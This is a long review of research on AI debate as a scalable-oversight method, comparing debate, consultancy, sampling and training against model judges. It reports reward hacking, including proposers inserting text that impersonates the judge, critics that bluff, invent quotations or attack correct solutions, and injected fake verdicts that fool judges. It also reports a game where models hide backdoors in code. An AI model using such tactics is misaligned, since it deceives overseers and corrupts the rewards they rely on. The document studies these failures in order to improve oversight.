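Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debaters argue with Claude 2, a weaker model, as the judge. They used tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Claude 2 did no better after reading the debates than when it answered alone. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit, and suggested repeating the experiment with later models.

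They also had GPT-4 debate itself on ten benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge. For comparison, they took the best result from four ordinary ways of prompting a single model, such as asking it to reason step by step. Debate did worse on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the best of four results on each benchmark is partly a matter of luck.

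GPT-4 already answered more than 70% of these questions correctly without help, which left little room for debate to improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues therefore turned to GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions designed to be hard to look up, on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. They report anecdotally that the debaters lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively on these questions.

Debaters assigned a wrong answer on MMLU also often conceded or pointed out the errors in their own solutions, and better prompts did not stop them. Concessions inflate judge accuracy, so the lack of any gain despite them is fairly strong evidence that debate did not help these models on these questions. This result does not show whether the advocates had nothing useful to add or the judge could not use what they said.

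### Nine tasks with Gemini advocates

Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger test with newer models. Three of their nine tasks hid a text from the judge, as QuALITY does. Five hid nothing: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA, synthetic logic puzzles called PrOntoQA, and a task where the judge chooses between two short programs for solving a school mathematics problem. The ninth, MMMU, used college-level questions with images. They sampled 128 questions from each task. The advocates were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Pro 1.5 could judge the image task, because the others read only text.

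On the tasks with hidden text, debate beat both consultancy and answering alone for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, which did as well without help. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the outcome depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
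| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, and Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 are therefore the most informative judges, and for them debate had a small advantage or none.

Kenton and colleagues had debaters submit the best of four drafts, but they chose the best draft differently from Khan and colleagues. They had no access to log-probabilities, and they thought it more principled to compare drafts with each other than with a placeholder. So they showed Pro 1.5 all four drafts and asked it to pick the most persuasive. The model that wrote the drafts therefore also selected them, while most of the judges were different models.

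Using a single draft instead of the best of four did not substantially lower judge accuracy, although the ratings suggested that selection had made the debaters more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-N is meant to imitate training. It is only mild because choosing among four drafts applies little selection pressure. In the toy debate where selection helped, going from one draft to four raised accuracy by three points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size, because the standard error of such a difference is about two points even with the 640 questions in the five text tasks with no hidden information.

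### Ratings for five debaters

To test whether stronger debaters make judges more accurate, Kenton and colleagues compared single-draft Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Pro 1.0 and Pro 1.5 with a best-of-4 version of Pro 1.5. Each debate consisted only of opening arguments. Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, split equally across the datasets. Kenton and colleagues' rating formula divides the rating difference by 500, where Khan and colleagues divide by 400, so a 100-point lead means winning about 61% of the time instead of 64%.

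Every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer. On tasks with hidden text, judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters, and the advantage of defending the right answer seemed to grow slightly. On tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were close together, judge accuracy barely changed, and the advantage showed no clear trend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on debaters when they can work on the problem themselves. They conclude that stronger debaters help, but less than on QuALITY, and that the QuALITY result may not carry over reliably to other tasks.

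The evidence that accuracy stays flat as debaters become more persuasive is weak, though. If debaters differ little in persuasiveness, nobody can tell how accuracy would respond to a large difference. One-round debates also give a better reasoner no chance to expose an error in the opponent's argument. Cutting the main debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, but those debates all used the same model on both sides.

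Some of the ratings may reflect a preference for familiar wording. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that models prefer text from their own family. The other four debaters were Google models, so such a preference could have raised their ratings relative to GPT-3.5's.

### When the judge misses a correct rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 of them on PrOntoQA's logic puzzles. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. Only one error came from poor debating by the side with the right answer.

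Human judges on QuALITY made mistakes mostly because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor evidence, which a better debater could fix. On PrOntoQA, a better debater would often repeat a point that the judge had already seen and ignored. This may explain why accuracy rose more steeply with debater strength on QuALITY than on PrOntoQA, and it supports the suspicion that Claude 2's reasoning held back the early trials.

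The 12 errors on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer chose a reading that supported it. Two came from obviously weak debating by the honest side, two from an inattentive judge, and one from a logical error by the judge. The last could not be settled without outside information. A more capable advocate might exploit an ambiguous question more skilfully, so the same gain in strength could help the judge on some questions and hurt on others.

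### Advocates that choose their own side

An advocate built from a better model also knows the right answer more often, which matters a great deal if the advocate chooses its answer but not if the experimenters assign it. Kenton and colleagues studied this without running new debates. They asked Pro 1.5 each question directly, then kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched its own. For open debate, they treated the debater with the matching answer as having chosen its side and its opponent as assigned to the other. Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of questions with hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of image questions.

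In open consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge as easily when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones. Which protocol is more accurate overall depends on how often the advocate is right. If the advocate is right 88% of the time, each percentage point lost on right choices lowers overall accuracy by 0.88 points, and each point gained on wrong choices raises it by 0.12. To be more accurate overall, debate must then gain more than seven points on wrong choices for every point it loses on right ones. If the advocate is right 71% of the time, debate needs to gain about two and a half.

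This helps explain why open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on the tasks with hidden text, even though debate was better at catching mistakes. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both protocols, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on catching wrong choices, because rewarding an advocate's mistakes in training will reinforce them.

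Judge accuracy can therefore rise with a better base model even if oversight doesn't improve. A judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 88% on the tasks with hidden text, and would score higher with a more capable consultant because it would choose the right answer more often. Best-of-N sampling cannot have this effect when the drafts are written after the advocate has picked its answer, because it can make a wrong choice more convincing but not less frequent.

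Advocates' own mistakes may also be harder to catch than wrong answers they are assigned to defend. Judges were about as accurate with right answers whether the consultant had chosen or been assigned them, but they were worse at rejecting wrong answers that the consultant had chosen. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a strong model makes its mistakes on harder questions than average. Assigning answers at random therefore understates how hard a consultant's own mistakes are to catch.

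### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue against using judge accuracy to measure oversight protocols. They imagine a protocol in which the advocate picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this protocol would beat most real ones on judge accuracy despite providing no oversight.

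Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an advocate does by arguing for the truth. Let p be the judge's probability for the right answer when the advocate argues for it, and q the judge's probability for the wrong answer when the advocate argues for that. The difference is

log p − log q

If the judge believes a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the result is about 0.29. A positive result means that an advocate trained to win the judge's approval would do better by being truthful.

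Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong solution to each problem. The advocates were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The reported scores use squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values, and the paper's formula for this version simplifies to 2(p − q). If the advocate argues for each side equally often, the judge's average probability for the right answer is one half plus a quarter of the score.

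| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument from one side | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

With this formula, the new measure ranks the protocols in the same order as the judge's average confidence in the right answer under random assignment, so the choice of measure matters less for these results than for protocols in which the advocate chooses. Debate beats the judge alone by only three to five points, on 100 questions and with one judge model.

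Consultancy's poor score is more striking, since the judge did far better after reading a single argument without asking any questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant leaves the judge open to manipulation. But some of the gap may come from differences in the prompts. The consultant was told that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct and that its sole goal was to convince the judge, while the advocates in the other protocols were told to argue as well as they could and look for a plausible reading that would make their answer right.

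The calculator was meant to give advocates a third advantage, besides information and reasoning. But the instructions for writing wrong solutions asked for conceptual mistakes and advised against simple arithmetic errors, because an advocate with a calculator was unlikely to make them. A calculator can do little to expose a misread question. The summary scores also combine advocates with and without the calculator, so they do not show how much it helped.

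### Persuasiveness on mathematics problems

In debate, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that advocates with higher expected scores also had larger score differences, which they interpret as reproducing the rising slope on QuALITY. The expected score is the reward an advocate would earn if it leaned towards whichever side earned more reward. But when a model debates a copy of itself, both quantities come from the same judge probabilities. Anything that makes the judge more confident in right answers tends to raise both, so they would be correlated even if persuasiveness had no effect on accuracy.

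Another inference-only experiment on GSM8K avoided this problem by rating debaters on their wins against each other. Seven models wrote one-round arguments for right and wrong solutions to 100 problems, and Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o judged them. Debate beat consultancy only slightly and did not consistently beat the judge alone. Judges were no more accurate with higher-rated debaters.

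The ratings did not follow capability. GPT-4o, one of the strongest of the seven models, came last with both Llama judges, sixth with GPT-3.5 Turbo and fifth when it was the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, came first with both OpenAI judges. GPT-4o may have been less willing to defend wrong solutions, or its style may have appealed less to the judges. Either way, persuasiveness was a poor stand-in for capability here, so a flat relation between ratings and accuracy is weak evidence about what a more capable advocate would do.

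The judges' preferences for similar models may have contributed. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with Llama 2 13B.

### Extrapolating to larger gaps

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's strength by its general ability on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' replies, rather than by persuasiveness ratings. It studies how performance in four oversight games changes with that ability. In each game, one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. In debate, the debaters are on one side and the judge is on the other.

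For each game, they fitted separate Elo ratings for the two roles and plotted them against general ability. They expected each curve to have up to three parts: a flat section where models are too weak to play the game, a straight rise, and another flat section where models play as well as the game allows. Where the data showed no plateau, they used a simple line.

On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed constant. QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues find this promising because a capable judge may withstand extremely persuasive debaters. But the debaters' constant ratings also mean judges did not benefit from stronger debaters. If stronger debaters had helped judges as they did in the QuALITY tournament, judges would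 have beaten them more often, and debaters' ratings would have fallen as their general ability rose.

Each dataset contributed only 20 questions, so only a fairly steep slope would show up. Chatbot Arena ratings are also an imperfect guide to ability, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. Voters may reward polish as well as substance, so even these ratings do not completely separate the two.

They also estimated how well oversight would work across a large capability gap. In the scheme they studied, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and the chain succeeds only if every step does. For a final system 400 Arena points above the first overseer, and with the number of steps that gave the best odds, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. Debate's lead is mostly due to its format, since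 a judge who picks at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the models in the debate experiment ranged from 1103 to 1377 Arena points and no two were 400 points apart. It depends on the fitted lines staying straight beyond that range.

In Backdoor Code, another game in the same study, one model hides a malicious change in a program and another looks for it. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were not noticeably more likely to escape detection than those of weaker attackers, at least with the models tested and fairly simple programs.

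### Critics that know more than the judge

A better base model should help a judge only if it can recognise mistakes that the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures this directly. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution, and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and argues for its view. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. Since the critic may agree with a correct solution, neither copy has to argue for something it judges false. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

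The problems came from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming tasks, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. If most solutions were correct, a judge could achieve high accuracy by approving everything, so the study reports macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct solutions and a score for identifying incorrect ones. A judge that approved everything when 60% of solutions were right would be 60% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.375.

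| Debater and judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
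| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones more reliably than the judge could after seeing only the solution. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked arguments less often when a critic was present. This difference predicted where debate helped better than the gap in solving ability did. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, a little under nine points, but debate helped one and barely changed the other. There were only five pairs, and the critic was better than the judge only in the pairs where the judge did not check less, so the study cannot show how much each condition matters.

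Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7 to 10 points lower than with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals did not change the scores. Adding a second consultant did not produce the same benefit on either of the two code pairs where it was tested, so the gain came from an independent check and not just from more text.

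Rerunning the same transcripts with a stronger judge shows that debate's advantage over consultancy depends on the capability gap between advocates and judge. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as judge raised the consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.805 but the debate score only from 0.833 to 0.837, so debate's lead shrank from 14 points to about 3. A simpler prompt for the smaller judge also cut the lead, to about 7 points, mainly by improving the judge's verdicts in consultancy.

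In all three pairs that benefited, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic itself, so the critic's ability to recognise errors seems to have set the limit. A better base model can raise that limit. Best-of-N applied after the critic's verdict is fixed can select a clearer explanation of an error or a more convincing defence of a wrong verdict, but it cannot change the verdict. Sampling several verdicts and keeping the most persuasive might change it, but that would help only if the scoring model could recognise the right one, and a scorer built to imitate the weak judge probably could not.

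## Training advocates to win, compared with sampling

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and choosing the best of N drafts can only preview what training would do. Since 2023, researchers at Anthropic, New York University (NYU) and Google DeepMind have trained advocates to win, so we can now compare best-of-N selection with actual training.

### Does best-of-N approximate training?

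After Khan and colleagues published the QuALITY results, a reader on an online forum was surprised that they had made debaters "more persuasive" without training them against the judge. The reader had expected the researchers to use the judge's gradients, which show how a small change in an advocate would shift the verdict. The reader argued that the findings would generalise much less without this, although experimenters could not compute gradients for a human judge.

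One person replied that best-of-N comes very close to what reinforcement learning does to a model. Valentine, who had worked on the paper, thought that best-of-N with the judge as its scorer reasonably approximates "moderate amounts of RL training", but that real training could apply much more pressure and spread the debaters' ratings more widely.

The cautious view fits the fact that selection can only go so far, while training compounds from step to step. But this difference matters only if advocates behave differently beyond the range that sampling reaches. If sampling is a good preview of training, training should repeat the QuALITY results, with judge accuracy rising in debate and falling in consultancy as advocates become more persuasive.

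In 2026, Arcadia Alignment defended sampling against the objection that it is far too weak because best-of-N uses about as many samples as one training step, and nobody trains for only one step. The team replied that a training step affects outputs only through the model's weights and barely changes the win rate, whereas selection acts on the outputs directly. In its experiments, the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 points as N increased, and in some settings accuracy began to fall, which the team takes as a sign of strong pressure.

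Arcadia Alignment still regards a good result under sampling as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. Sampling selects an answer to each question separately, so it cannot reveal habits that a model learns on some questions and carries over to others, such as a trick that fools the judge on any topic.

### Anthropic's trained debater and trained judge

Ansh Radhakrishnan, who also worked on the QuALITY paper, had already observed a trick of this kind in a research update (Anthropic, 2023). The task was almost the same as in that paper. Debaters in Anthropic's earlier attempts had not engaged with their opponents, so each debater now wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Radhakrishnan first confirmed that best-of-N raised the debaters' ratings, then began training them.

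A version of Claude 2 wrote one argument for each answer, and the judge read both. Each argument's reward was the judge's log-odds for the answer that argument defended. If the judge gave answer A an 80% chance, the argument for A received a reward of log 4, or about 1.39, and the argument for B received −1.39. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write arguments like the one the judge favored. The judge learned at the same time from 1,586 training questions with their correct answers.

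Before the judge was also being trained, the debater learned a formula for defending wrong answers. It conceded that the other answer might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured its own. This worked on the judge whatever the question was about. Radhakrishnan reports that the problem disappeared once the judge was trained alongside the debater.

The debater's rating rose with training and with N, and combining the two raised it further than either did alone. Judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions.

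These accuracy figures pool debaters of every strength at each stage of the judge's training, so the gain came from a better judge. Radhakrishnan also plotted accuracy against the debaters' ratings and found no strong effect, which he attributes to the limited capability of the models at the time. The choice of questions may also help explain the lack of a strong effect. Before training, the arguments raised the judge's accuracy only about six points above what it could guess without them, whereas Khan and colleagues chose questions on which an unaided judge did no better than chance.

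Another obstacle is that accurate quotations can support a wrong answer, as in a debate from the strongest version, which was trained for 50 steps and chose the best of sixteen drafts. The question was where Dan took Blote, who was looking for a time machine. Dan had taken him to a prison, where people "do time". The debater for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, accurately quoted Blote admiring the "assembly area" and the bars from which he thought the machines were built. The other debater quoted the passage with the barred door, but the program could not match the quotation exactly and marked it as unverified, and the judge had been told to trust only verified quotations. A stronger debater on the right side could have avoided this by copying more carefully, but the wrong side's quotations would still have been genuine.

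### Sixteen advocates on one scale

In July 2024, the NYU Alignment Research Group published a progress update that put sampling and training on the same scale. Arnesen, Rein and Michael started with four models that had learned from transcripts of earlier debates:

- Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on 102 debates between people
- Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned on the same debates
- Mixtral fine-tuned on 969 transcripts, most of them by GPT-4-Turbo
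- the third model after further training to win

They used four values of N for each, giving sixteen advocates. Fine-tuning was necessary because the original models rambled and opened with phrases such as "Good morning, judge".

The further training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs for the same prompt more likely relative to the worse one, while keeping the model close to its starting point. For best-of-N, the team scored each draft against two simulated opposing speeches instead of the placeholder that Khan and colleagues had used. A larger model, more transcripts, DPO and a higher N each raised the win rate.

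Standard GPT-4-Turbo was a poor judge for this purpose. It was overconfident and tended to agree with whoever was arguing. Two handwritten attacks each raised its error rate by ten points. One added the question and the wrong answer to the start and end of a speech, and the other ended a speech with a fake verdict in the judge's own format. After the researchers fine-tuned the judge on human judges' verdicts, its accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, both attacks stopped working, and it no longer favoured consultants.

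With this judge, accuracy rose with the advocates' skill, as it had for Khan and colleagues. To test whether debate contributed to the rise, the NYU team created two new baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads one consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side, as in a debate, but the advocates are trained differently. Debaters train to beat an opponent in front of a judge who reads both sides, whereas consultants train to convince a judge who reads only their side.

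Debate was more accurate than ensembled consultancy but did not differ significantly from double consultancy (p = 0.38). Accuracy also rose with advocate skill at almost the same rate in debate and double consultancy. A rise in accuracy with skill is therefore weak evidence that competition makes more persuasive advocates lead judges to correct answers. Better advocates may find better evidence for each answer, and a judge who can compare the evidence will tend to choose correctly whether or not the advocates are competing.

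The NYU team did not find this surprising, because debaters who each write one speech cannot answer each other. The team expected any benefit from competition to appear in longer debates or with more capable models.

Accuracy in ordinary consultancy did not fall as advocates became more skilled, and may have risen slightly. These advocates also used best-of-N, so best-of-N sampling alone cannot explain the sharp fall in accuracy on QuALITY. The NYU researchers attribute the difference to their judge, since GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants 80–92% of the time.

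### Training Llama 3 for two-round debates

Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the longer debates later that year in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters were copies of the open model Llama 3 8B, which the researchers first fine-tuned on 2,574 debate speeches. Of these, 2,010 came from Khan and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-4-Turbo chose the best of 32 drafts. The starting model had therefore learned to imitate arguments selected by sampling, so the study did not cleanly compare training with sampling.

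The model then debated itself to produce training data. At each of its two turns, one debater wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. This gave four debates and three pairs of speeches to compare. A second-round speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that debater. A first-round speech's score was the average over the two debates that followed it, so a strong opening that led to weak follow-ups scored poorly.

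Standard DPO records only which speech in a pair was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting a target for how often the model should prefer the first speech:

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r1 − r2)))

where r1 and r2 are the judge's confidence after each speech, and γ is 7 for debate. If the confidence is 0.8 after one speech and 0.6 after the other, the target is about 80%. If the speeches score almost the same, the target is close to 50% and the model learns little from the pair. They ran two rounds of training, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The judge was again a GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, and it stayed frozen while the debaters trained.

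The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, a lead of about 269 Elo points, compared with the 214 points that GPT-3.5-Turbo gained from best-of-16 on QuALITY. But the NYU team counted a win when the judge's average confidence over both side assignments exceeded 50%, which widens the measured gaps between debaters, so these figures cannot show that training improved debaters more than sampling did.

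Judges were about four percentage points more accurate on 433 new questions with the fully trained debater than with the starting model. Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million for this gain. Four points is about 17 of the 433 questions, so the test presumably pools many debates about the same questions, which makes it weaker evidence that the gain would appear on other stories.

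Accuracy rose with skill on both easy and hard questions. A question counted as easy if the starting model chose the right answer when it could pick its own side. This is encouraging, because a gain only on easy questions would suggest that debate helps less on hard questions, where people need it most.

In consultancy, skill had no clear relation to accuracy. The starting consultant convinced the judge 36% of the time and the trained one about 50%. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the judge must have gone from accepting 54% of right answers to 68%, and from 18% of wrong answers to 32%. Training would then have helped consultants equally on both sides, because this sceptical judge left them room to improve on both. Training reproduced the rise in debate accuracy that sampling had predicted, but not the fall in consultancy accuracy. The sampled advocates in the progress update produced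 no fall either, so the change of judge explains its absence better than the change from sampling to training does.

### What competition added

Averaged over all stages of training, accuracy rose with each step from a lone consultant to a debate:

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two consultants, one at a time | 72% |
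| Double consultancy | Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and seven of those points came from hearing both sides and comparing them. Competition can account for at most the other two. The gap did not come from rebuttals either, since judges were just as accurate when debaters trained for one-round debates gave a single speech each. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that exposing an opponent's errors, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had relied on, affected the verdicts.

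Competition may still affect what advocates learn. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. Nearly all the quotations in the trained consultant's second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that repetition and unsupported claims work equally well for right and wrong answers, so rewarding them cannot make judges more accurate. These tactics may also look weaker beside an opponent's evidence.

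This could explain why accuracy did not rise with the consultants' skill in double consultancy, although it rose with the debaters' skill in debate. Accuracy and skill had risen together in the progress update, but those advocates wrote only one speech, and most of their differences in skill did not come from training.

Arnesen and colleagues also had a standard GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, judge the speeches. Win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. They conclude that consultants learned more tricks specific to one judge. However, the consultants' win rates covered a much narrower range than the debaters', which tends to lower a correlation even if the arguments transfer equally well.

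In both NYU experiments, the advocates were weaker models than the judge, and their advantage was access to the story. The team had tried judges such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B but found them too error-prone. The results therefore show the effect of training a better-informed advocate to win, and may not apply to an advocate that reasons better than its judge.

### Training against a weaker judge on mathematics

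In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an advocate model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdict supplies the reward. The advocate started slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it.

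In the baseline, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate, a critic argued against the solution before the judge voted, and its reward was the share of unfavourable votes. The same model played both roles and trained on both. For comparison, the team also trained a proposer using the answer key instead of the judge's votes.

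The proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The difference between debate and the baseline was larger after the peak, when the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, much like the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with sampling. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because developers cannot tell when to stop training without an answer key.

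The baseline proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues do not say how often the model inserted such comments before training. If it was very rare, best-of-16 would almost never have produced them, and an experimenter could easily have missed the problem. Sampling can predict that accuracy will rise and then fall without revealing the tactic that causes the fall.

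In early debate runs, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The team therefore set limits of 50 to 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. Khan and colleagues had already needed word limits for the same reason when they used sampling. But the limits may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that, with current models, critics will hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

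Even with word limits, the critic did not become more honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because its reward was higher when the judge rejected a solution. When the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the proposer reply then brought peak accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

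The critic's dishonesty matters less if the aim is only to train the proposer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a summary of the paper of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. On this view, a persuasive critic is useful if it forces the proposer to write better solutions, even when some of its objections are false. This argument does not apply when someone relies on the debate itself to reach a verdict.

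The paper also describes a concurrent project by other researchers that trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. There too the proposer became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to raise spurious objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which led its developers to restrict its reasoning. A model that can already solve the problems has little room to improve at them, so training may mostly reward persuasion.

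In another experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for moving the judge towards the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward depended only on its own classification. Recognising a wrong solution is evidently a different skill from convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong.

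Training and sampling experiments seem to give different answers about whether the critic needs to learn. In preliminary runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In Arcadia Alignment's sampling experiments, adding a critic usually helped, but optimising it made little further difference. The tasks, models and critics all differed, so the choice between sampling and training may not explain the discrepancy. Arcadia Alignment intends to compare its sampling measure with full training runs.

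## An image game with adjustable optimisation and trained judges

A language model that trains against a judge, or chooses among its own drafts, can improve both its evidence and its phrasing, so it is hard to tell which changed a verdict. Irving and colleagues' original proposal for debate included a game played with pictures, where phrasing plays no part. In 2026 other researchers rebuilt this game with players whose optimisation they could adjust and judges that could learn.

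### The 2018 game

Two players see a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, but the judge does not. One player must name the true digit and the other a false one. They take turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total. The judge, a small neural network, chooses between the two digits from those pixels alone. Players cannot fake pixels but can choose misleading ones.

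Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, then left it unchanged. They did not train the players. Instead, before each move, a search program tried thousands of continuations and used the judge to determine how each would end. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the players chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

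Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only the digit's own pixels, not the black background, so an honest player could not show that part of an 8 was missing.

The experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether the opponent was necessary. A single player choosing the pixels might have helped the judge just as much, or misled it.

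### Selection without rhetoric

The 2026 version adds this comparison. It divides each picture into 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them, which allows 58,905 views of a picture. In consultancy, one player names a class, such as the digit 4, and reveals all four cells. In debate, the proposer names a class, then the proposer and an opponent reveal two cells each. The opponent tries to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's class.

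The images come from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The researchers also made a "whitened" copy of each dataset, in which every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels does no better than chance on these copies.

The players write nothing, so length, tone and confident wording cannot affect the verdict. Every revealed cell is really part of the picture. The players calculate how the judge will respond to each possible view and name whichever class they can get it to score highest, without trying to recognise the picture themselves.

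A consultant playing perfectly is much like a best-of-N advocate that considers all 58,905 views and uses the judge itself as the preference model, so it never mispredicts the judge. If its answers get worse as it optimises harder, this can only be because the judge's approval is a poor guide to the truth.

### Quantilization as a dial

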